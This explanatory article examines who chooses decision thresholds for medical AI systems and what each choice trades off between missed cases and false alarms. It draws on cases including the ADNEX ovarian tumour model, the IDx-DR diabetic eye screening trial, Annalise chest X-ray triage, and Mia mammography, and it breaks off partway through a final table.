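# Who Sets the Accuracy Operating Point for AI Advice in Medicine

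## What an operating point is and what choosing one decides

Medical AI systems that detect or predict disease usually give each patient a score, often an estimated probability between 0 and 1, but decisions about care, such as whether to refer a patient, are yes or no. The software therefore uses a decision threshold, the score above which it raises a flag, makes a referral or gives a warning. The operating point is the system's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who are ill but causes more false alarms among those who are well, and raising it does the reverse. Changing the threshold doesn't change the underlying model, so someone has to decide separately how to balance missed cases against false alarms.

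Researchers have studied this decision in unusual detail for ADNEX, a statistical model for ovarian tumours. Before surgery, it estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, using the patient's age, a blood marker called CA125 and features such as the tumour's diameter and proportion of solid tissue. An oncology centre can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and other hospitals can use it to decide whom to refer, but the estimate alone doesn't determine either choice.

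### From a score to a yes or no

Any threshold sorts patients into four groups: ill and flagged (true positives), ill and unflagged (false negatives), well and flagged (false positives), and well and unflagged (true negatives). Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system leaves unflagged. Calculating either requires knowing who has the condition, which nobody knows when the flag appears. A clinician looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, which depends on how common the condition is.

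Suppose a clinic runs a system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and can choose between two thresholds. A second clinic uses the same system on 1,000 patients, but only 20 of them have it. For simplicity, assume the system has the same sensitivity and specificity at both clinics.

| Ill patients per 1,000 | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Well, flagged | Positive predictive value |
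|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Lower | 95% | 70% | 95 | 5 | 270 | 26% |
| 100 | Higher | 80% | 90% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | Lower | 95% | 70% | 19 | 1 | 294 | 6% |
| 20 | Higher | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |

At the first clinic, the software finds 15 more ill patients with the lower threshold and raises 180 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra case. At the second, it finds 3 more and raises 196 more false alarms, or about 65 for each extra case. With the lower threshold, about one flag in four is correct at the first clinic and one in sixteen at the second, although the software and its error rates are the same. A low share of correct flags matters most when a flag could lead to something irreversible. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of deaths in neurological intensive care, reports that nearly 70% of the patients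 its model classed as high risk survived to discharge, and warns against using that threshold to limit treatment.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing an operating point on the curve. Developers often report the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, measured an area of 0.91 for ADNEX in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. They point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the area unchanged, because the ranking would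 be the same, but no woman would then score high enough for anyone to recommend advanced surgery.

Dividing by 100 would destroy calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 women to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 turn out to have it. ADNEX was not well calibrated in the same 894 women, who had 23% more malignancies than its probabilities implied. A hospital applying a 10% threshold there would have failed to flag some women whose real risk was above 10%, so its rule would have been stricter than it intended. In the invented example, patients who score between the two thresholds have about an 8% chance of being ill at the first clinic and 1.5% at the second, so a score calibrated at the first clinic would overstate their risk at the second.

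### The harm and benefit behind a threshold

Decision theory supplies a rule for where the threshold should lie. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the condition. Let *H* be the harm of acting needlessly, compared with leaving a healthy patient alone, and *B* the benefit of acting rightly, compared with missing an ill one. Acting brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

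*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

The threshold is therefore *t* = *H*/(*H* + *B*). If the benefit of treating a real case is nine times the harm of treating a healthy person, *B* = 9*H* and *t* is 10%. Any threshold also implies a ratio of harm to benefit. A threshold of 5% means accepting 19 false positives for each true positive, and a threshold of 40% means accepting three false positives for every two true positives.

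These ratios are limits that apply to a patient exactly at the threshold, and the flagged group as a whole has fewer false positives per true positive. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, and 414 of those flagged had cancer while 164 did not. That is about 0.4 false positives per true positive, far below the limit of nine, because most flagged women scored well above 10%.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this kind of reasoning for treatment decisions in a 1975 paper. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, place that paper among what appear to be the first formal medical analyses of thresholds. Pauker and Kassirer's later article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), gave two thresholds, a probability above which a test is worth doing and a higher one above which the doctor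 should treat without testing. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) applied decision theory to the cut-off of a diagnostic test and found that the best value depends on whether the physician is concerned with harm to health, financial costs or the information the test yields.

Putting numbers on *H* and *B* is the hard part. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, did it for ADNEX by estimating the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe illness under each outcome. Their estimates were 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one, 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour and 0% for a benign tumour correctly left alone. The benefit of detection (*B*) is then 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of a false alarm (*H*) is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. Where specialists have long waiting lists, each false positive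 delays someone who needs care, which raises *H* and therefore the threshold. Ordering a scan calls for a lower threshold than operating.

In the patients whom Wynants and colleagues analysed, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61% at the 6% threshold. At 10% the figures were 97% and 70%, and at 50% they were 76% and 90%. A single sensitivity figure in a brochure for such a model therefore depends on the choice of threshold, which implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

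The formula also assumes that *p* is right. Dominitz and Manski found that when a prediction model is wrong in form, as they think most are, a threshold that would be ideal with a correct model can lead to poor treatment choices. Recalibrating the model for the local population removes part of the problem, but it does not determine what *H* and *B* should be.

### Why the Youden index hides a value judgement

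Many developers avoid the question of harm by using a statistic to choose the threshold. One such statistic, popular in some clinical fields, is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The "optimal" threshold is the one that makes the index largest. The biostatistician William Youden introduced the index in 1950, writing that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". But Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this assumption holds only when exactly half of the population is ill.

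In the invented clinic with 100 ill and 900 well patients, one more missed case lowers sensitivity by 1/100 and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900, so the index treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. In the clinic with 20 ill and 980 well patients, the ratio is 49. The index selects the higher threshold in both clinics (0.70 rather than 0.65), but nobody at either clinic has decided that a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, or 49. If three quarters of a population are ill, the index treats a false alarm as three times as bad as a missed case. Smits doubts that any decision maker's values change with prevalence in this way. An oncologist, for example, is unlikely to think a missed lung cancer is worse in a woman than in a man because fewer women have the disease.

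Smits objects to using the index by default, but does not reject it altogether. Screening for a rare disease, where a positive result leads only to a doctor's visit, may justify weighting misses heavily, as the index happens to do. Minimising the total number of errors has a similar fault as a default, because it counts every error as equal. For ADNEX, that rule gave a threshold of 31%, at which the model missed 12% of malignant tumours, compared with 3% at a threshold of 10%.

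A fixed target for sensitivity, such as "find at least 90% of cancers," can also mislead. Van Calster and colleagues argue that such a target has no basis in decision theory, even though it sounds like a medical standard. It limits the share of cancers missed but not the number of healthy people flagged for each cancer found. Depending on how common the cancer is and how well the model separates patients who have it from those who don't, that number could be small or very large, and meeting the target might take very different thresholds.

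### What clinicians say and what they do

One way to set a threshold is to ask clinicians. For the ADNEX model, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor accepts 19 needless advanced operations to treat one cancer properly, compared with 1.5 at 40%. A 10% threshold is a common recommendation, but the range suggests that informed people can want quite different settings for the same model and operation.

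People can judge whether the model is useful without settling the disagreement. Van Calster and colleagues compared strategies by net benefit, which is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives weighted by *t*/(1 − *t*). ADNEX had a higher net benefit across the whole range than giving advanced surgery to every woman or to none. The margin was sometimes small. At 10%, ADNEX's net benefit was 0.44, while the published counts give about 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery, because almost half of these women had cancer.

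Another method infers the threshold from what physicians already do. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues did this for statins, which lower cholesterol, in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior* (2021). They calculated the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke for 4,705 Stanford Medicine patients with no history of arterial disease or diabetes, then fitted a curve relating that risk to the chance of a statin prescription. The chance of a prescription reached 50%, the point at which physicians as a group were undecided, at a risk of 23.0%. It reached 22.2%, the overall share of patients who received a statin, at a risk of only 3.6%. Treatment guidelines used cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20%, so the data support a strict or a lenient threshold depending on which point on the curve one uses. Patel and colleagues think only the 50% point has a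 meaning in decision theory. They also warn that past practice may be outdated or biased, and that a hospital that adopts an inferred threshold could make those faults permanent.

Averages of this kind can hide wide differences between doctors. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) showed glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure and worked out a treatment threshold for each of 56 specialists. The mean threshold was a 23% risk of glaucoma over five years, and the most common values were between 10% and 20%. Some specialists would have treated nearly all the patients and others nearly none.

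What physicians say and what they do can also differ within one institution. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, applied several methods to one decision, whether to give hospital patients a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. They used records of 47,889 patients at Cleveland Clinic hospitals and a survey of 214 physicians.

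| Basis for the threshold | Clot risk at which to treat | Share of patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any net health benefit, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Cost-effectiveness at $100,000 per year of healthy life | 1.0% | 30% |
| Physicians' behaviour (half of patients treated) | 1.25% | 26% |
| Padua score, a common points checklist | 1.5% | 19% |
| Physicians' stated tolerance for needless treatment | 5.4% | under 4% |

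The physicians' stated threshold was more than four times the one their prescribing implied. Even the implied threshold describes their behaviour only loosely, since 61% of the patients received the drug but only 26% were above it. The lowest threshold would produce the fewest clots and major bleeds, 15.1 per 1,000 patients, compared with 15.9 at the cost-effectiveness threshold and 17.4 at the physicians' stated one. But lowering the threshold from 0.9% to 0.3% would mean treating 1,035 more patients for each event avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on money and on whether a clot and a major bleed are equally harmful, as Mittman and colleagues assume. The Youden index gave a threshold close to the cost-effective one, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

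### The same choice in a language model

A version of this problem arises for each claim a language model might include in its answer to a medical question. If a false claim does harm *H* and a true one brings benefit *B*, the model should include the claim only when its probability of being correct exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*). If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, that probability must be above 90%. Otherwise the model should leave the claim out or decline to answer (abstention). A stricter threshold reduces the answer's informativeness, usually measured by the number of separate claims it contains. The reliability required of the answer as a whole, for example that 90% of its claims be correct, is called the factuality level, and researchers have developed methods for filtering claims to reach it. The calculation is harder to apply here than to a tumour score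 because one answer may contain both a drug dose and a remark about diet, and an error in one could do far more harm than an error in the other. The model's confidence must also be calibrated before it can be used to set a meaningful threshold.

### Who can set the threshold

A model's mathematics does not determine its threshold, so different parties may choose it. NHSX's *Operating Point*, a web page from a former digital unit of Britain's National Health Service, says that AI developers would typically do so. A vendor may then sell the product as a locked algorithm, software whose model and threshold stay fixed in use unless the manufacturer issues a new version. A regulator can limit its approval to particular settings. Professional bodies also set thresholds. For example, an American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline recommended considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted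 five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%.

Elsewhere, local organisations choose the threshold. A public health programme may adjust it to the number of confirmatory tests it can afford, and a clinic network may write its own rules for warnings. Hospitals often control the settings of their clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or recommendations. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a health system that shows its clinical team the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and lets the team choose. The choice should account for workload because of alert fatigue, the decline in attention to warnings when many of them are irrelevant or repeated. Clinicians can override an alert, meaning they dismiss it and proceed, so a threshold that seems safe does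 little to protect patients if staff override nearly all the alerts it produces.

Patients rarely help choose thresholds, although *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to discuss thresholds with patient groups and clinical experts before testing a model's usefulness. Wynants and colleagues would go further when there is time to talk. Because patients' values differ, they would give patients the probability and let them apply their own thresholds.

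These arrangements differ in who chose the setting, on what evidence, who can change it, and who bears the errors. In almost every case, more than one group bears the errors, and the party that chose the threshold may not be among them. A false negative harms a patient whose illness goes untreated, while a false positive affects a healthy person who undergoes a needless test or operation, the staff who must respond to the flag, and anyone waiting behind that person in the queue.

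## Diabetic eye screening: a threshold locked before the trial

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), software that looks for the disease in photographs taken at a primary care clinic. It was the first AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis autonomously, without needing a clinician to interpret the images or check the result.

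Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye and send them to the company's server. Separate detectors search for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient. If the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, which means moderate or worse disease or swelling of the central retina, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should have another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, staff retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient if the new photographs are also too poor.

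The clinic does not receive a score and cannot control the threshold. The options the company added for customers in 2021 covered things like file names, image formats and a dark display mode, according to an FDA filing published online by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy.

### What "exceeded" means in the trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report the study behind the FDA's decision. In 2017 they enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye ran the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images with a different camera, and expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged those images without seeing the AI's results.

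The researchers had both a grade and an AI result for 819 people. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and missed 25. It also flagged 65 of the 621 others. The published sensitivity and specificity differ slightly from the rates calculated directly from these counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also adjusts for the deliberate recruitment of some people with very high blood sugar.

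| | Null hypothesis | Endpoint | Result (95% interval) | Worst case (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2) | 80.7% (76.7 to 84.2) |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7) | 89.8% (85.9 to 92.7) |

According to the paper's abstract, the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints". For sensitivity, this means that the estimate of 87.2% was higher than the endpoint of 85%. The interval reaches down to 81.8%, so the true figure could well be below 85%. The trial's hypothesis test showed only that sensitivity was above 75%. As the methods section explains, the researchers used 85% to calculate how many patients they needed, so that a system with a true sensitivity of 85% would have at least an 85% chance of passing that test. For specificity, the difference between exceeding the endpoint and passing the test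 hardly matters, since the whole interval lies above the endpoint.

In the worst case, with the AI wrong about all 40 people for whom the reading centre had no completed grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The system would still have passed, because the bottom of the confidence interval is above 75%, although the top is below 85%. The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the same percentages but describes a calculation with 35 ungraded people, all of whom had the disease.

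Most of the missed cases were less severe. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the system flagged 37 of them. When the graders also used a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, they found sight-threatening disease in 51 people, and the system had flagged 47 of them.

### Who chose what

IDx, the company that built the system, set the threshold and paid for the trial. Michael Abràmoff, the paper's first author, was a shareholder, director and employee of IDx. Such a company could be tempted to adjust its software once results came in, so IDx hired an outside firm to lock the whole system before the study began. That firm also held the images and results and denied IDx access to them until the data were final. These steps prevented IDx from choosing whichever threshold looked best in the trial.

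The FDA influenced the test the system had to pass. The researchers designed the study with the agency's advice on endpoints and statistics, and attribute the 85% and 82.5% figures partly to regulatory requirements and partly to the number of people they expected to enrol. These figures limited the company's choice of threshold but did not determine it, because several thresholds might have met both.

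Abràmoff and colleagues don't explain why the company chose this threshold, and they give no results for any other. They report that an almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the clinics. They think the trial's reference standard was harder to match, since the graders saw more than twice as much of the retina and could detect swelling that doesn't show in ordinary photographs. Newly trained clinic staff also took poorer pictures than professionals would have, and the trial enrolled a less selected group of patients. Even when the software is locked, its sensitivity still depends on the photographers, the patients and how experts define the disease.

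When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also created a new category for retinal diagnostic software and attached special controls, which are requirements for every device in the category. Manufacturers must test sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under realistic conditions, and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. They must train users, publish the device's performance with confidence intervals, and write a protocol stating what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The 85% and 82.5% endpoints applied only to this trial, and a later manufacturer could ask the FDA to accept a different balance.

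### Why needless referrals seemed tolerable

Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity a "patient safety criterion" because the system's main job is to find people who need an eye specialist. They treat specificity as important, but less so than sensitivity. A person flagged in error sees a specialist, who can recognise the mistake before treatment starts, so the harm of a false positive (*H*) should be small.

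The FDA reasoned similarly. In its summary, it identified false negatives as the main risk. It gave little weight to false positives because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway, though it noted that needless referrals "might lead to alarm fatigue". The agency also thought the risk from a missed case was manageable. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a repeat test may find it in time, and annual eye examinations will catch some of the missed cases.

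An annual eye examination is an unreliable way to catch the software's errors. The case for putting the software in primary care is that most people with diabetes don't have these examinations on schedule, and someone who has just received a negative result may feel even less need to go. Even when they do go, the examination can miss the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye with a lens and a light found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. Those figures are also a strong argument for using the software.

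The argument about false referrals also leaves out some of the burdens. A patient may lose a day's work or have to pay for the visit, and each unnecessary appointment lengthens the queue. In the trial, 65 of the 238 people flagged, or 27%, had mild retinopathy or none. Patients might have had views on whether finding the other 173 justified those referrals, but the company's submission contained no specific information on patient perspectives.

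The system was designed around sensitivity, but its specificity ended up higher than its sensitivity. A lower threshold would have found some of the 25 missed patients and raised the number of false referrals above 65. Without results at other thresholds, nobody outside the company can work out how many extra false referrals there would have been for each extra case found, or whether the paper's own reasoning would have supported a lower threshold.

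### Changing the software through a new submission

The outside firm's lock ended with the trial, and the company has since been able to change its software, subject to FDA rules. Its protocol for the special controls covers technical changes that would alter false positive or false negative results, and specifies how large a change requires a new submission. Moving the threshold alters those results, so any substantial move would presumably require a new submission. The usual route is a 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

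The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, has used this route for other changes. The version that the FDA cleared in June 2021 (K203629) had a new interface with step-by-step instructions, and the company provided no new clinical data because it judged that accuracy would be unaffected. A year later, and nearly nine months after the application date, the FDA cleared version 2.3 (K213037). This version had a new image-quality classifier, which checks whether photographs are good enough to analyse. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* includes the company's comparison of the old and new versions on stored images from 850 people in the original trial.

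| | Trial version (2.0) | Updated version (2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People with no result | 31 | 41 |
| Ill, flagged | 173 | 171 |
| Ill, missed | 25 | 24 |
| Ill, no result | 5 | 8 |
| Well, flagged | 65 | 61 |
| Sensitivity among people with a result | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity if "no result" counts as a miss | 85.2% | 84.2% |

The new version flagged two fewer people with the disease, yet its official sensitivity rose slightly, because the calculation excludes anyone without a result. These differences are far too small to show that either version is better. They do show that the image-quality check, which the company also controls, affects the operating point even if the disease threshold stays the same. A stricter check moves difficult cases out of the accuracy figures and into the "no result" group. This does little harm if clinics refer those patients, as the label instructs, but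 if clinics don't, some could go undiagnosed.

### Changing it under a plan approved in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option by writing predetermined change control plans into law. A manufacturer describes a future change when it applies for authorisation, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make that change without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the new version fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer should not release it.

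The 2024 version of the same guidance lists types of change that might qualify, including retraining a model on new data, adding compatible cameras and improving performance in a particular group of patients. A plan may also provide for different versions at different clinics if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them. The list does not include changing only the threshold, and none of the six worked examples does this.

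The closest example is a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, and the plan allows sensitivity to differ from the original by no more than a fixed margin. The FDA would thus accept in advance a possible small loss of sensitivity in return for fewer false alarms. In the guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers how they will prevent a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity, or the reverse, but leaves "unacceptable" to be defined for each device.

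A change of threshold alone fits awkwardly into this scheme, because changes in a plan should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Retraining can sometimes reduce both false positives and false negatives, but moving the threshold of an unchanged model reduces one by increasing the other. Calling that an improvement depends on a judgement about how much harm each error does. The listed criteria don't rule out such a change, but a manufacturer would have to defend that judgement as well as its test results.

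The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives broader advice on what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage risk over a product's life. In July 2026 the agency still listed it as a draft, not for implementation. Both documents are non-binding and cover only software that the FDA reviews as a medical device, which leaves out some AI health advice.

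### What locking protects and what it costs

Locking the threshold keeps the trial evidence applicable to the product people use. If a clinic could move the threshold, the trial's 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity would no longer apply there. Few clinics could measure the new error rates themselves, since the trial needed a specialist reading centre to find out which results were wrong. Locking is especially useful for an autonomous system, because primary care staff may not feel able to judge a retina and no specialist reviews the images before the patient gets the result. It also stops a clinic from quietly raising the threshold to cut its referrals.

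The software gives very repeatable results under the conditions the company tested. In a separate study, three operators used two cameras to photograph 24 people ten times each. For 23 of them, the result was the same every time an image set was good enough to analyse. But both cameras were the same model, the Topcon NW400, and the FDA's authorisation covers no other. A clinic that owns a different camera has to buy this one or do without the software. The restriction is reasonable because another camera might produce images with different colour or sharpness, and the same threshold could give a different sensitivity and specificity. The company would need evidence for each new model, although a change control plan could now set out the tests in advance.

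Patients vary more than cameras do, and a label can't standardise them. Specificity in the trial was higher in people over 65, probably because younger retinas often have a bright reflection that the software can mistake for fatty deposits. A clinic with many young patients can therefore expect more false referrals from the same threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 people were Asian and three were American Indian or Alaska Native, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

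Positive predictive value will also differ between clinics. It was 73% in the trial, where about 24% of people had more than mild retinopathy, partly because investigators deliberately recruited people with high blood sugar. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 51% at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and about 33% where 5% do. A clinic with so few cases and a six-month wait for the nearest eye specialist might reasonably want a higher threshold, while a clinic whose patients rarely return for a second test might want a lower one. The company could seek clearance for more than one threshold, as a maker of chest X-ray software has done, but a clinic using IDx-DR can only decide whom to test and how much effort to put into getting patients to their appointments.

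## Chest X-ray triage: one device cleared at several thresholds

Clinics receive IDx-DR with one locked threshold, but the FDA has cleared Annalise Enterprise, a line of triage software from the Australian company Annalise-AI, at several. The software analyses X-rays as they come in. If it detects possible signs of a condition it covers, it notifies the hospital's imaging system, which moves the X-ray up a clinician's worklist. It never moves an X-ray down. A clinician still reads every X-ray, and the clearance does not cover using a result to rule out a condition or as the only basis for a decision.

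A missed case therefore does a different kind of harm here than in eye screening. The film keeps its place in the queue, and the patient loses the chance of an earlier reading. A false flag moves a film ahead of others, so the patients behind it wait a little longer even though the software never lowers their priority.

### Nine false flags for each extra missed fracture

In March 2023 the FDA cleared a version that looks for vertebral compression fractures, in which a bone in the spine partly collapses. It sorts worklists for clinicians in bone health and fracture follow-up programmes. The company tested it on 589 adult chest X-rays from four US hospital networks. Radiologists judged that 272 showed a fracture and 317 did not. The company's summary, which the FDA (2023) published, gives results at two thresholds. Sensitivity was 89.3% and specificity was 89.0% at a threshold of 0.3849, compared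 with 85.3% and 90.9% at 0.4834.

Suppose a hospital runs the software on 10,000 films and 5% of them show a fracture, though the real share will depend on the patients' ages, among other things. Of the 500 fractures, the software would miss about 54 at the lower threshold and 74 at the higher one. Of the other 9,500 films, it would flag about 1,045 at the lower threshold and 865 at the higher one. The higher threshold therefore misses 20 more fractures and avoids 180 false flags, or nine for each extra miss. A fracture programme should prefer it only if avoiding nine needless reviews is worth more than finding one fracture sooner. If only 1% of the films showed a fracture, the higher threshold would avoid about 47 false flags for each extra miss.

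The ratio is also uncertain because very few of the test films scored between the two thresholds. The published percentages correspond to 11 such films with a fracture and six without. With three fracture-free films instead of six, the ratio would have been about four to one, and with nine it would have been about 13 to one.

### A better model and a longer list of thresholds

In April 2025 the FDA cleared a newer version that covers fractures, air around the lung (pneumothorax), a more dangerous form called tension pneumothorax, fluid around the lung, and free air in the abdomen. The FDA's summary (2025) lists three thresholds for fractures and five for each of the others, 23 in all. For pneumothorax, sensitivity falls from 97.1% at the lowest threshold to 90.7% at the highest, while specificity rises from 88.2% to 96.7%. The table applies the fracture thresholds of both versions to the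 same imaginary 10,000 films.

| Version | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fractures missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3849 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 54 | 1,045 |
| 2023 | 0.4834 | 85.3% | 90.9% | 74 | 865 |
| 2025 | 0.460 | 93.4% | 85.8% | 33 | 1,349 |
| 2025 | 0.500 | 92.6% | 90.9% | 37 | 865 |
| 2025 | 0.550 | 87.1% | 94.7% | 65 | 504 |

At a threshold of 0.500, the 2025 version raises as many false flags as the 2023 version did at 0.4834 and misses half as many fractures. Changing the old model's threshold could not have achieved this. But the gain may be somewhat overstated, because the company reused test films from its earlier applications. It kept them out of the training data, but a developer who knows how earlier versions performed on those films can end up favouring changes that happen to suit them.

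The trade-off between false flags and missed fractures also varies across the thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.460 to 0.500 avoids about 120 false flags for each extra missed fracture, while raising it from 0.500 to 0.550 avoids about 13. Few programmes would want the lowest threshold at this prevalence, although the figure of 120 depends on only about two fractures in the test set.

### Who picks from the list

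The company does not explain in either chest X-ray summary who picks a hospital's threshold or whether the hospital may use an unlisted value. In Britain the thresholds are adjustable. A conference poster by Pettit, Ryan and colleagues, three of whom worked for Annalise, describes "tuning of thresholds for the subject population" and a deliberately high-sensitivity setting. An American hospital that used an unlisted value would have no published accuracy figures for it. FDA rules for this class of software require the label to give diagnostic accuracy with confidence intervals, so the company would probably need a new clearance before offering other values.

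The same rules, which Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise* reproduces, set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. A manufacturer has to show "effective triage", for example that clinicians review the flagged images sooner. The company (now filing as Harrison-AI Medical) mentioned a "typical, but not prescriptive" bar of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity in its application for a device that detects strokes on brain scans. The FDA (2026) cleared that device in March at ten operating points, five for scans with thin slices and five for scans with thicker ones. Sensitivity at one of them is 78.1%, below that bar.

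The company chose to compare its software with an existing product, Rapid NCCT Stroke, which had a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 95.1% for blockages in large arteries of the brain. It argued that its own software carried less risk because its sensitivity was higher at every available operating point, while its specificity stayed above 80%. This argument gives little weight to false flags. At its least specific operating point, the new software flags 16.8% of scans without the condition, compared with 4.9% for the older product. The comparison is rough because the two companies tested for different kinds of stroke, but it suggests the FDA will accept quite different balances of sensitivity and specificity within one class of device.

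### When the imaging equipment changes the scores

A well-tested threshold can fail on equipment it wasn't tested on. Mia, from Kheiron Medical Technologies, scores mammograms between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling a woman for further tests if her score is at least 0.1117. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), researchers ran Mia on 55,916 past screens from a regional service in Scotland. Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's area under the curve was 0.95, which means it ranked the women well and the main fault was the threshold. Kheiron had tested Mia on several makes of mammography machine, but never on the model this service used.

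The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the local screens, and the company worked out a new threshold of 0.2938. This exposed a second problem. On each of four machines, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%, and the jump coincided with a software upgrade on the machine. Mia had not changed, and the upgrade did not make the human readers less accurate. Kheiron then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images taken after it.

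The researchers tested the new thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for tuning. With the original threshold, Mia would have recalled 21,929 women and found 298 of the 303 cancers that the service had detected. With the new thresholds, it would have recalled 5,896 women and found 277. It would have missed 21 more cancers but avoided about 16,000 false recalls, or roughly 760 for each additional cancer missed. Mia would still have recalled 13.0% of the women, more than twice the 5.4% recalled by the first human reader, who found 261 of the cancers. The study was retrospective, so Mia's errors did not affect anyone's care.

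Kheiron chose the thresholds by making sensitivity and specificity as nearly equal as possible. Like the Youden index, this rule does not take harm into account. Many people would probably accept one more missed cancer in exchange for 760 fewer false recalls, particularly when human readers also examine every mammogram, but the method did not require anyone to consider that trade-off.

### Separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients

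Patients differ within a single hospital too. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, looked for separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients at a university hospital in Munich. They worked with Siemens Healthineers staff on a chest X-ray system that was not yet on the market. They measured the system's sensitivity at many thresholds on 563 selected X-rays that six radiologists had read, then applied the same thresholds to 15,786 routine X-rays from 2018 and counted how many it would flag. The second step needed no expert readings, which made the larger sample practical.

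They lowered each threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would have added more than one percentage point to the share of films flagged. They describe this as the furthest a hospital could reasonably go, so a hospital might choose a threshold between the original and the lowered one. Another radiologist checked the results by reading 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient films, chosen at random.

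| Finding and patients | Threshold, vendor's → tuned | Sensitivity | Films flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
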